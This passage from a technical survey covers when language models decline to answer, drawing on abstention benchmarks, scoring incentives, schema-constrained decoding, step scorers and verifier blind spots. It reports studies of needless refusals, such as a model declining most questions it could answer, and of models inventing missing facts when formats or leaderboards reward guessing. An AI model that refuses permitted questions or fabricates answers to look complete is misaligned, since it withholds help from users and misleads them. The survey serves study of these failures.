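| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52% | 48% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 20% | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63.0% | 74.1% |

Compared with Sol, Astra gave about 24 fewer right answers and 39 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, or about 0.6 right answers lost per wrong one avoided. The models differ in other ways too, so declining to answer may not explain the whole difference. Sol answers more questions correctly, but Astra scores higher if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses more than about 0.6.

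A strict accuracy target can make a model abstain on almost every question. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a target of 75% accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, for 7-billion-parameter models that got 57% to 59% right when they answered everything. Their best model answered 38 of the test questions (3.0%), 30 of them correctly, and the system withheld about 700 other correct answers. A sample of 38 answers with 30 correct is also too small to establish that the true accuracy is above 75%.

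### Why a single figure misleads

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a program that answers questions from a fixed database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but few people would want to use it.

A model can get a low hallucination rate on a published leaderboard by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions that reports accuracy, a hallucination rate and an index. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right, and is the share of those it answered wrongly instead of declining. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, publishes the leaderboard in *All evaluations*. On one version, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate,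 at 1%. It must have declined nearly every question it didn't know the answer to.

Accuracy and the index together give a much better picture, because subtracting one from the other gives the share of wrong answers. These figures come from successive versions of the leaderboard by Artificial Analysis:

| Model | Index | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
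| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Fable 5.2 gave half as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1 without declining more often, so the improvement came from answering more questions correctly. When it did not answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer more often than it declined.

Four pairs of figures are needed to judge a system that can decline:

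- coverage and selective risk
- right answers lost and wrong answers avoided, compared with answering everything
- the share of answerable questions declined and the share of unanswerable questions answered
- coverage and selective risk for each group of users or type of question

### Confident errors and needless refusals

A threshold can't remove errors that the model is confident about, and in some models those are most of the errors. Luo and colleagues compared models on questions that all of them got right or all got wrong. A model trained only for accuracy had an average confidence of 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong. On types of question absent from its training data, it got 53.1% right among the half it was most confident about and 52.6% among the top tenth, so declining another 40% of the questions did not improve its accuracy.

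Needless refusal is the opposite failure, and it is hard to define. Wilcox and colleagues count any refusal as false when the right answer is among the options. By that standard, 63% of Astra's responses were false refusals. But a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question about an obscure Arctic finding has good reason to decline, even when the right answer is among the options, and Astra was right about nine times out of ten when it did answer. Removing the right answer raised the share of refusals by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models seem to decline mainly because a question is hard, and seldom because they detect that every option is wrong. No expert checked the questions, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong.

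### Questions that have no answer

Some questions can't be answered by anyone. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. They made maths problems unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question.

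AbstentionBench tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Larger Llama models were hardly better at declining to answer than small ones. Models trained to reason at length were worse than the models they were built from. The share of unanswerable questions they recognised fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in maths and science, where the training had improved accuracy. The models often invented the missing information. They frequently mentioned doubts in their reasoning but left them out of the final answer.

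When Kirichenko and colleagues gave one model, s1, more reasoning tokens, it got more answerable problems right, but its ability to decline stayed the same or got worse. They suspect the training is responsible, since it rewards definite answers. A system prompt that described when to decline helped both kinds of model without causing many needless refusals. The main comparison used only two reasoning models, and the language model that judged the responses agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so the 24% figure is approximate.

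*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) later supported the finding on reasoning in a different setting. It tested whether models that plan a robot's actions would decline impossible or unclear instructions about a picture. GPT-5.4 models declined fewer instructions with more reasoning effort, and model size again made little difference. The best of the six main models declined 39.0% of the instructions. On average, the models declined 41.3% of instructions that referred to an object that wasn't there, but only 2.6% of those that could refer to several objects.

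Newer models are generally better at abstaining, though progress is uneven. On *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents abstain when they should, GPT-4o averaged 33.0, GPT-5 49.6, GPT-5.1 40.6 and GPT-5.5 52.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the leading models from the three large American laboratories, with 59.5.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but don't decline to answer the unsolvable ones. If so, a probe on the model's activations could catch some unanswerable questions that can't be identified from the written answer.

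Catching more unanswerable questions usually means getting fewer answerable ones right. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) compared single models with systems of cooperating agents on questions about images. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone got 66.2% of the answerable questions right and recognised 52.8% of the unanswerable ones. With several agents working in sequence, the figures were 46.2% and 90.7%. If both kinds of success count equally, the multi-agent system does better only when more than about 35% of the questions are unanswerable.

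### Unequal coverage between groups

A single abstention threshold can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) found this with image and text classifiers on five datasets. Abstaining more often could also widen the accuracy gaps between groups. The problem was worst when a classifier relied on a misleading cue, such as the background of a photograph.

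Suppose two groups each ask 100 questions, and the system would get 90 right for group A and 60 for group B. A misleading cue makes it confident about many of its errors for group B. After it applies the threshold, the results might be:

| Group | Answered | Right among answered | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 80 | 90% | 98% |
| B | 35 | 15 | 60% | 43% |
| Both | 117 | 95 | 75% | 81% |

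Group B gets fewer answers with the threshold, and those answers are worse than before, although the threshold appears to work if you look only at the last row. Separate thresholds for each group can control the error rates, but group B would then get even fewer answers. Only a better confidence score for group B would both lower its error rate and give it more answers.

### Does scoring reward guessing?

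Models may decline to answer too rarely because developers choose them using tests that never reward declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. When a wrong answer scores no lower than declining, guessing is always the best policy, so a model that admits its uncertainty will rank below an otherwise identical model that guesses.

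An earlier step in the argument concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts will be at least about the fraction of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Later training could teach it to decline these questions, but scoring models on accuracy discourages that.

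To test the incentive, Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 factual questions from SimpleQA. They also tried a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so it would lower a model's score on an ordinary leaderboard. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, including the value of declining, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

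Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt included the rule. They would have scored higher by declining every question.

That result also supports the objection that stating a penalty, the proposed remedy, may not change a model's behaviour enough. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. The models in Kalai and colleagues' study declined more as the penalty rose, possibly because SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, while Mohamadi and colleagues used maths, medical and science exams. Training doesn't easily solve the problem either. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with varying penalties stated in the prompt, its share of refusals changed by only 8 percentage points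 between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 percentage points across separately trained models.

Everyday questions also come without a scoring rule, so a model could learn to be careful only when the prompt mentions a penalty and still guess for ordinary users. The reasoning about incentives is sound, and the experiment shows which scores favour a safeguard. But it doesn't measure how much developers' pursuit of those scores has contributed to hallucination, so the size of the effect is unknown.

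Benchmarks have changed only a little since 2025, mostly through the addition of separate hallucination tests. One of these, AA-Omniscience, penalises wrong answers and has a leaderboard of current models. Kalai and colleagues still found in 2026 that the vast majority of popular benchmarks gave no credit for declining to answer. They argue that extra hallucination tests are not enough as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing.

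### What happens after a question is declined

In many systems, a person takes over. If the system answers a share c of the questions with error rate r, and reviewers get a share h of the rest wrong, the overall error rate is

c × r + (1 − c) × h

The maths system of Uesato and colleagues answers 70% of questions (c) and gets 2.7% of those wrong (r). If human reviewers answered the rest and got 5% of them wrong (h), the overall error rate would be 3.4%, compared with 12.7% without abstention. But the declined questions tend to be the hard ones, so h is likely to be higher than the reviewers' usual error rate.

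Review also takes time. If a system receives 10,000 questions a day and answers 70% of them, reviewers get the other 3,000, which take 150 hours a day at three minutes each. If the staff can handle only 2,500, the queue grows by 500 questions a day, and the operator has to hire more people or loosen the threshold. At the 3% coverage in the MedQA example, the system saves hardly any work because reviewers still handle 97% of the questions.

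A refusal is more useful if it explains what is missing. For example, someone who asks how much medicine to give their dog needs to hear that the dose depends on the dog's weight. *Abstain-R1* (2026) scores the clarification that follows a refusal, which earlier benchmarks could not do because they lacked the labels.

Users may also ask again when a model declines to answer. An experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues gives an idea of the effect, although they designed it as a way to recover answers. They trained a small model with a penalty of 1 on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Whenever it declined, they repeated the prompt, up to 64 attempts in total. The share of refusals fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and the share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%. About 96% of the answers given on the first attempt were right,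 compared with about 79% of those gained by asking again.

An error guarantee set for single attempts doesn't cover users who repeat a question after a refusal. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes the threshold, a user who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. An operator can reduce this risk by detecting repeated questions and either continuing to refuse them or sending them to a person.

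### Ways to recover coverage

Passing declined questions to another model is a more controlled way to try again. Mohamadi and colleagues arranged their five MATH models in a cascade. The most cautious one, trained with a penalty of 10, gets each question first. If it declines, the question goes to the model with the next lower penalty, and so on down to the one with no penalty.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average model calls |
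|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, penalty 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% | 1 |
| Cascade of four models | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 |
| Cascade of five models | 90.0% | 10.0% | About 0% | 1.58 |
| Majority vote of 16 | 91.1% | – | – | 16 |

The full cascade nearly matched the vote with about a tenth of the calls, but its fifth model added about two wrong answers for every right one, so it is worth including only when wrong answers do little harm. The cascade of four was barely better than the single model with a penalty of 1, which needs fewer calls and doesn't require training more models.

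For longer texts, the system can make an uncertain claim vaguer instead of deleting it. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, call this selective abstraction. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a response and splits it into single claims.
2. It gives each claim a confidence score.
3. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions and scores those too.
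4. The system keeps the most specific version that passes, or drops the claim if none does.
5. The model combines the selected claims into a new text.

A model that is unsure of Amelia Earhart's exact birthday could give only the month or the year. Goren and colleagues measure the information lost in such a change by counting how many people in a public database fit each claim. Of about 12.4 million people, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. On their information scale from 0 to 1, "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the vaguer claim keeps about 72% of the information.

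Selective abstraction makes uncertain claims vaguer instead of deleting them. In tests on five models, it lowered the average risk across the risk-coverage curve by 20.7% on biographies and 13.2% on questions from 38 subject areas, compared with deletion. The largest reduction was 35.6%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. The method takes about as long as giving the model more reasoning effort, and it can't correct a false claim that the model is sure of. A vague claim can also be true but useless, for example when a patient needs an exact dose.

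Training can also improve the confidence score on which the threshold depends. Luo and colleagues rank a batch of N answers from least to most confident and give the answer at rank r the weight

1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

Each answer's weight is added to the score if the answer is right and subtracted if it is wrong. With five answers, an error subtracts 0.20 points at the lowest rank and 2.28 at the highest, so the model learns to give high confidence only to answers that are likely to be right.

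On questions that combine several facts, the most confident tenth of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers were 66.0% correct after this training, compared with 45.5% after training for accuracy alone and 53.5% after training that also rewarded calibration. On other kinds of questions, the gain over the untrained model was smaller, from 59.1% to 62.0%. The model's stated confidence was less well calibrated than with the calibration reward, so an operator has to set the confidence threshold from labelled examples.

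## How the techniques help and hinder one another

A required format can stop a model from declining to answer, because a refusal has to fit the format too. If a field accepts only "positive", "negative" or "mixed", a valid record must contain one of the three, even when there is no evidence for any of them.

### Forms with no place for "I don't know"

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how often models invent information in this situation. In the main test, 13 models saw a social media post with its number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, and had to describe how people were reacting. Any concrete description was therefore an invention. The models answered the same question in prose, in JSON with an escape value ("insufficient evidence" or an empty field), and in JSON without one. At this stage the prompt asked for the format and nothing enforced it. The table shows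 how often the models invented a reaction:

| Model | Prose | JSON with an escape value | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly, since it almost always reported the lack of evidence until the format prevented it. Haiku and Opus kept their rates low in the last column by breaking the format. In all 40 of its trials, Haiku explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. A program that expects JSON would treat those replies as failures, but it would at least detect them.

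For most of the other models, the format can't be the main cause. Sonnet and seven of the nine open models already invented a reaction in more than 85% of their prose answers, so they had little room to get worse.

An escape value also helps only if the model uses it. Usman repeated the test with enforced decoding on five open models, running 40 trials on each. Even when the schema permitted "insufficient evidence", all five invented an answer every time. They never used the escape value for the general sentiment, the main themes or the sample reaction. They used it 12 times for the level of controversy, but those records already described the reaction in the other fields. Token blocking is unlikely to explain this, because the schema permitted the escape value and the same models had invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers.

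The type of field also matters. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in forms about 20 support calls with no transcripts. When the forms had no escape value, it chose a customer sentiment in all 20 and invented complaints in three, but never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. A required list of options is therefore the riskiest kind of field, and the easiest to fix, by adding an escape value to the list.

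A warning in the prompt is a poor substitute for an escape value in the schema. When the schema had none, telling the models not to infer sentiment made no difference for four of the six. It worked completely for one, phi-4, which left every field empty.

The samples are small, with 40 trials in most conditions, 20 for each kind of support ticket and 10 per model for the added instruction. The change in GPT-5.5 is too large to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for a result of 40 out of 40 is 91% to 100%. But the test items came from templates and covered only two kinds of document, and the results differed between them. Sonnet invented the crowd's reaction in 90% of trials but refused all 20 times to invent a customer's words.

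If a schema allows empty fields, the program that reads the output should distinguish an empty field from a missing one, as Ferguson and colleagues do in *ExtractBench*. A missing field may mean that the model overlooked a value in the document, while an empty field means that it reported finding none. If the record has a value where the document has none, false information enters the database.

### Choosing a tool or none

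A model also needs an escape value when it chooses a tool. A request about the weather should go to the weather tool, but a legal question should go to no tool if none fits. Developers often restrict the answer to a list of tool names plus "None", which guarantees a readable choice.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested what this restriction does to correct refusals. The test used 200 requests in two versions, one with the right tool among the ten on offer and one without it. Three Qwen3 models answered each version in English and Korean under three conditions:

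- free decoding, with up to 256 tokens
- free decoding that stopped at the end of the first line
- a single line restricted to the ten tool names and "None"

With five runs of each combination, this came to 36,000 requests. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of correct refusals and the second is the share of requests for which the model chose the right tool:

| Model and language | Free decoding | One line | Restricted list |
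|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0%, 26.0% | 59.0%, 16.5% | 35.5%, 43.0% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0%, 18.5% | 44.0%, 6.0% | 63.5%, 38.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0%, 33.8% | 74.5%, 34.0% | 50.5%, 45.0% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0%, 30.9% | 61.5%, 30.5% | 48.5%, 41.0% |
| 4B, English | 57.0%, 12.9% | 57.0%, 66.6% | 48.2%, 72.5% |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2%, 6.0% | 57.7%, 55.2% | 59.7%, 68.7% |

Compared with free decoding, the restricted list raised the share of right tools in every row but lowered correct refusals by up to 29.5 percentage points. Whether it helps overall depends on what share of requests need a tool. In English, the smallest model lost 29.5 points on requests that needed no tool and gained 17.0 on those that did, so it had a net gain only if more than 63% of requests needed one. Averaged over the six rows, the break-even point is about 33%. This calculation assumes a needless tool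 call is no worse than a missed one, which is optimistic if the tool can send money or delete files.

The loss is surprising because "None" was always on the list. The models ran at temperature zero, so a refusal that was exactly "None" should have survived the restriction. The lost refusals probably began with text that the list blocked, perhaps an explanation or just a space, leaving a tool name as the most probable permitted text.

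In the second row, which covers the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered correct refusals by 20.0 points, and the restricted list then raised them by 19.5. Without the middle condition, a reader would see only the net drop of 0.5 points and miss both effects.

Lee also examined the 698 cases where no suitable tool was available and the restricted list turned a wrong answer into a correct refusal. In 545 of them, the one-line answer was unreadable. None contained a correct decision that the scoring rules had rejected. The restriction mostly replaced unusable text with a valid choice, and there is little sign that it improved the models' judgement. This count uses the one-line condition as its baseline, so some of the errors the restriction corrected came from cutting the answers short.

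The problem may be less severe in ordinary use. The models received plain text to continue, without the chat formatting they had learned during training, and they produced far fewer unreadable answers when Lee added that formatting. All three models were also small.

### Schemas that stop tool calls

Requiring a model's output to follow a schema can stop it from using tools entirely. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed that a business assistant stopped searching the web once they required its replies to follow a JSON schema. They then tested seven models on tasks that needed outside information, with five runs per condition. Every model called a tool in every run when it had tools but no schema. When they added a schema, the six open models never called a tool, while the seventh model, GPT-5.4-mini, was unaffected.

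The researchers traced the cause in one serving system. The Qwen models start a tool call with a tag that opens with an angle bracket, but the schema required the reply to be a JSON object, which opens with a brace. The engine therefore blocked the tag, no matter how high a probability the model gave it. Changing the size of the schema, telling the model that it had to use a tool, and training it further made no difference, because the engine blocks tokens after the model has computed their probabilities. Five runs per condition is very few, but with this mechanism more runs would give the same result. The evidence is weaker for the open models with other tool-call formats, since the trace covered only the Qwen format.

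The receiving program still treated the replies as complete. One model left the lists of findings empty, and another put "Simulated Web Search Results" in the field for a buyer's background. Some records had a field indicating that a search was needed.

Li and colleagues fixed the problem with two passes. The model first calls its tools without a schema, then writes the record with the schema enforced and the tool results in its input. The share of runs that both used tools and returned a valid record rose from 0% to 100%, but the method requires a second model call and a longer input. An engine can also avoid the conflict in one pass if its grammar allows either a tool call or the final record.

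### Step scores as a reason to decline

Process supervision and abstention are easier to combine, because a system that already scores solutions to choose the best one can decline to answer when even the best score is low.

Uesato and colleagues tried this on grade-school maths problems. They compared models that had learned from complete worked solutions with models that had learned only from final answers, and chose among 96 samples by majority voting or with a scorer. These were the error rates before any abstention:

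| Training and selection | Wrong final answer | Faulty working behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Worked solutions, outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions, step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Final answers, outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |

They then let the system decline when the chosen solution scored below a threshold. With worked solutions and the step scorer, errors among the answered questions fell from 14.1% to 2.7% at 70% coverage, and to 1.5% at 50%. (The paper's summary puts the 2.7% next to an error rate of 12.7%, but the 12.7% belongs to a different version of the system, with further training by reinforcement learning.)

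Out of 1,000 questions, declining the first 300 withheld about 122 wrong answers and 178 right ones, or 1.5 right answers for each wrong one. Declining another 200 withheld only 11 more wrong answers and 189 more right ones, or about 17 right answers for each wrong one. Declining those extra 200 would make sense only where mistakes are extremely harmful.

When the generator had learned from worked solutions, declining 30% of the questions cut the error rate by a factor of about five, whether the scorer was trained on step labels or final-answer labels. When the generator had learned from final answers, the factor was three. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a scorer's confidence is more reliable when the reasoning behind right answers is usually sound. On these problems, the outcome scorer also learned much of what a step scorer learns. Its scores for individual steps matched the human step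 labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77%. The two kinds of scorer might differ more in subjects where bad reasoning often leads to a right answer.

Uesato and colleagues set their threshold to decline a chosen share of questions, so only the order of the scores mattered. A threshold based on payoffs also needs calibrated scores. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found in *Know What You Don't Know* that step scores are often poorly calibrated. They had six models complete each of their own unfinished solutions many times, then compared the share that succeeded with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The scores were usually too high.

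Their remedy, the QR-PRM method mentioned earlier, retrains the last layer of the scorer to predict several percentiles of the success rate instead of one number. For the 10th percentile, training penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, so the scorer learns to give a cautious figure. These are the expected calibration errors before and after, for four of the models:

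| Generator | MATH-500 | AIME competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279, 0.094 | 0.236, 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237, 0.152 | 0.284, 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.098, 0.086 | 0.355, 0.098 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 0.110, 0.086 | 0.508, 0.069 |

The 0.004 is less impressive than it looks, because the smallest Llama model solved only about 0.4% of the AIME problems and a scorer could do well by always predicting failure. The 0.508 is more worrying, because it means that the original scores for a long-reasoning model were wrong by about 50 percentage points on average on hard problems.

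Park and colleagues used the corrected scores to decide how many solutions to sample. With the original scores and the smallest Llama model, the system stopped after about one sample per problem and got 22.8% of MATH-500 right, compared with 47.6% for a fixed 64 samples. With the corrected scores, it got 46.2% right using 64% as many samples. They mention abstention as another use but did not test it. The original scores' overestimates would also let many wrong answers past an abstention threshold.

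Later methods address the same problem. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) learns a range of possible success rates from the scorer's internal features, and BetaPRM, by Li and colleagues, estimates how reliable each score is.

### Stopping a doubtful solution early

A score for unfinished work also lets a system abstain before the model has written a long wrong answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small probe on the model's activations to estimate, at every token, the chance that the current solution will end correctly. The system stops when this estimate falls below the value of handing the question over. If a right answer is worth 1 and a handover is worth 0.4, a solution with a 30% chance of success is not worth finishing. A PRM trained on completion labels estimates the same chance after each step and could replace the probe, but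 Davidov and colleagues did not test one.

The rule was tested on two small models. On grade-school problems, abandoning 10% of the solutions raised accuracy among the rest from about 88% to 92%, losing roughly one right answer for each wrong one avoided. On olympiad problems, Phi-3 got 16% right when it finished every solution. When the system abandoned 90% of its solutions, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. Per thousand problems, this lost 96 right answers and avoided 804 wrong ones. The system usually stopped in the first half of a solution. Deciding from the question alone saved more tokens but was less accurate.

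The rule can stop too soon if solutions sometimes recover. Suppose a solution has a 30% chance of success, and its next few steps will reveal whether the chance is really 90% (one time in four) or 10% (three times in four). Stopping now is worth 0.4. Waiting, then finishing only the promising solutions, is worth

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.525

The extra steps are worth writing unless their penalty exceeds 0.125. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal only for a model that already makes the best choice at every token, which rules out lucky recoveries.

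*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) describes a system that keeps two running measures of evidence, one for accepting the current answer early and one for giving up. The system becomes more likely to accept an answer as the intermediate answers stabilize. It gave up on unsolvable problems much more often than on solvable ones.

Early stopping can conflict with an enforced format. If the system stops halfway through a JSON record, the program reading the output receives an incomplete record. It is safer to stop while the model is still reasoning freely and return a separate record indicating that the system declined.

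### A pipeline in numbers

The effects are easier to compare in one system. Suppose a company uses a model to turn 1,000 requests into database records. The numbers here are invented:

| Setup | Right | Wrong | Unreadable | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free decoding | 736 | 184 | 80 | 0 |
| Enforced format | 776 | 224 | 0 | 0 |
| Enforced format with abstention | 690 | 60 | 0 | 250 |

Of 1,000 records decoded freely, 80 are unreadable and 80% of the other 920 are correct. Enforcing the format makes the 80 unreadable records valid and leaves the others unchanged, but only half of those 80 are correct. Overall accuracy rises from 73.6% to 77.6%.

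The number of wrong records in the database also rises, from 184 to 224. With free decoding, the program detected all 80 failures and could retry them or send them to a person. After enforcement, 40 of them become right records and 40 become wrong records that look like any others. If an unreadable record does no harm beyond the work of handling it, this change is worthwhile only when a wrong record does less harm than a right one does good.

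A single error rate can hide this change. Among the readable records, the share of wrong ones rises from 20% to 22.4%, even though the system now gets more requests right. *EviBench* (2026), a benchmark of product questions with missing or conflicting evidence, calculates its hallucination rate only from outputs that fit the schema. Breaking the format on the hardest questions could lower a model's hallucination rate, so readers need to consider that rate alongside the share of valid outputs and the accuracy.

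Now the system declines the 250 requests with the lowest confidence. This removes 164 of the 224 errors but also withholds 86 right answers, and the error rate among the released records falls from 22.4% to 8%. Let L be the harm of a wrong record divided by the benefit of a right one. Declining loses about 0.52 right answers for each wrong one avoided, so it helps when L is above 0.52. Compared with free decoding, the complete pipeline releases 46 fewer right records and 124 fewer wrong ones, so it does better when L is above 0.37. These thresholds don't include the work of dealing with 250 declined requests instead of 80 unreadable ones.

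### Shared blind spots

Suppose the company adds a step scorer that chooses better solutions and corrects 60 of the 224 errors. How many errors the final system releases depends on which ones it corrects. Abstention already catches 164 of them and misses 60. Assuming that the confidence scores of the other answers stay the same, there are three simple cases:

| Errors that the step scorer corrects | Errors still released |
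|---|---|
| Only those that abstention misses | 0 |
| A random selection | 44 |
| Only those that abstention already catches | 60 |

In the last case, the step scorer still helps, because the system now correctly answers 60 requests that it used to decline. But the scorer removes none of the errors that reach the database. This case is plausible because a fluent solution to a slightly misread question could get high step and confidence scores.

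Adding more checks has the same limit. Suppose each check passes 10% of ordinary errors, but a fifth of all errors are in a blind spot where every check passes them. One check then passes 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 28% of the errors. If three checks were independent, they would together pass only 0.28³, or about 2%. With the shared blind spot they pass

0.8 × 0.1³ + 0.2 ≈ 20%

and no number of further checks can bring this below 20%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) develops this argument for repeated samples from one checker and for different checkers with similar weaknesses. It also concludes that developers should test a checker on the errors of the model it will check. A checker can be excellent at finding planted mistakes and still miss the ones that a particular model tends to make.

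Checkers with different weaknesses can reduce the problem. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated four checkers with independent blind spots and rejected an answer if any checker objected. This lowered the remaining error rate from 25% to 14%, but needed four checks per question. Sending a random 40% of the answers to a perfect checker lowered it only to 22%, because most of those checks went to answers outside the blind spot. The simulation had blind spots built in, so it shows how the remedies compare but not how common the problem is in real models.

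### Why the threshold has to be reset

An abstention threshold depends on everything that happens before it. Taking more samples is enough to make an old threshold unsafe. Suppose a wrong solution has a 2% chance of scoring above 0.9, and the system releases answers that do. On a question where every sample is wrong, a single sample gets through 2% of the time. If the system draws 16 independent samples and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that a wrong answer gets through is

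1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

The scorer and the threshold haven't changed, but the system now picks out the scorer's worst overestimates.

Replacing the generator causes a different error. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* splits the error in a step score into two parts:

score − success rate of the new generator = (score − success rate of the old generator) + (success rate of the old generator − success rate of the new generator)

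The old generator wrote the continuations used to label the scorer's training data. If the scorer gives 0.80 at a point from which the old generator succeeds 75% of the time and the new one 45%, the score is 0.35 too high for the new generator. The scorer's error on the old generator accounts for 0.05 of this. The other 0.30 comes from using the scorer with a weaker generator, so better training on the old generator's solutions would not remove it.

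A new schema can distort confidence scores too. In the earlier example with a "risk" field, blocking raised the probability of the token *med* from 0.20 to 0.50. A system that measures confidence after blocking would report higher confidence because the model had given a higher probability to an answer the schema didn't allow. Measuring confidence before blocking avoids that distortion, but an abstention threshold set under free decoding may still be wrong, because the new format can also change the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.

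After any of these changes, the developer has to run the calibration questions through the whole system again and label the new answers, because the old scores and labels belong to answers the system may no longer give.
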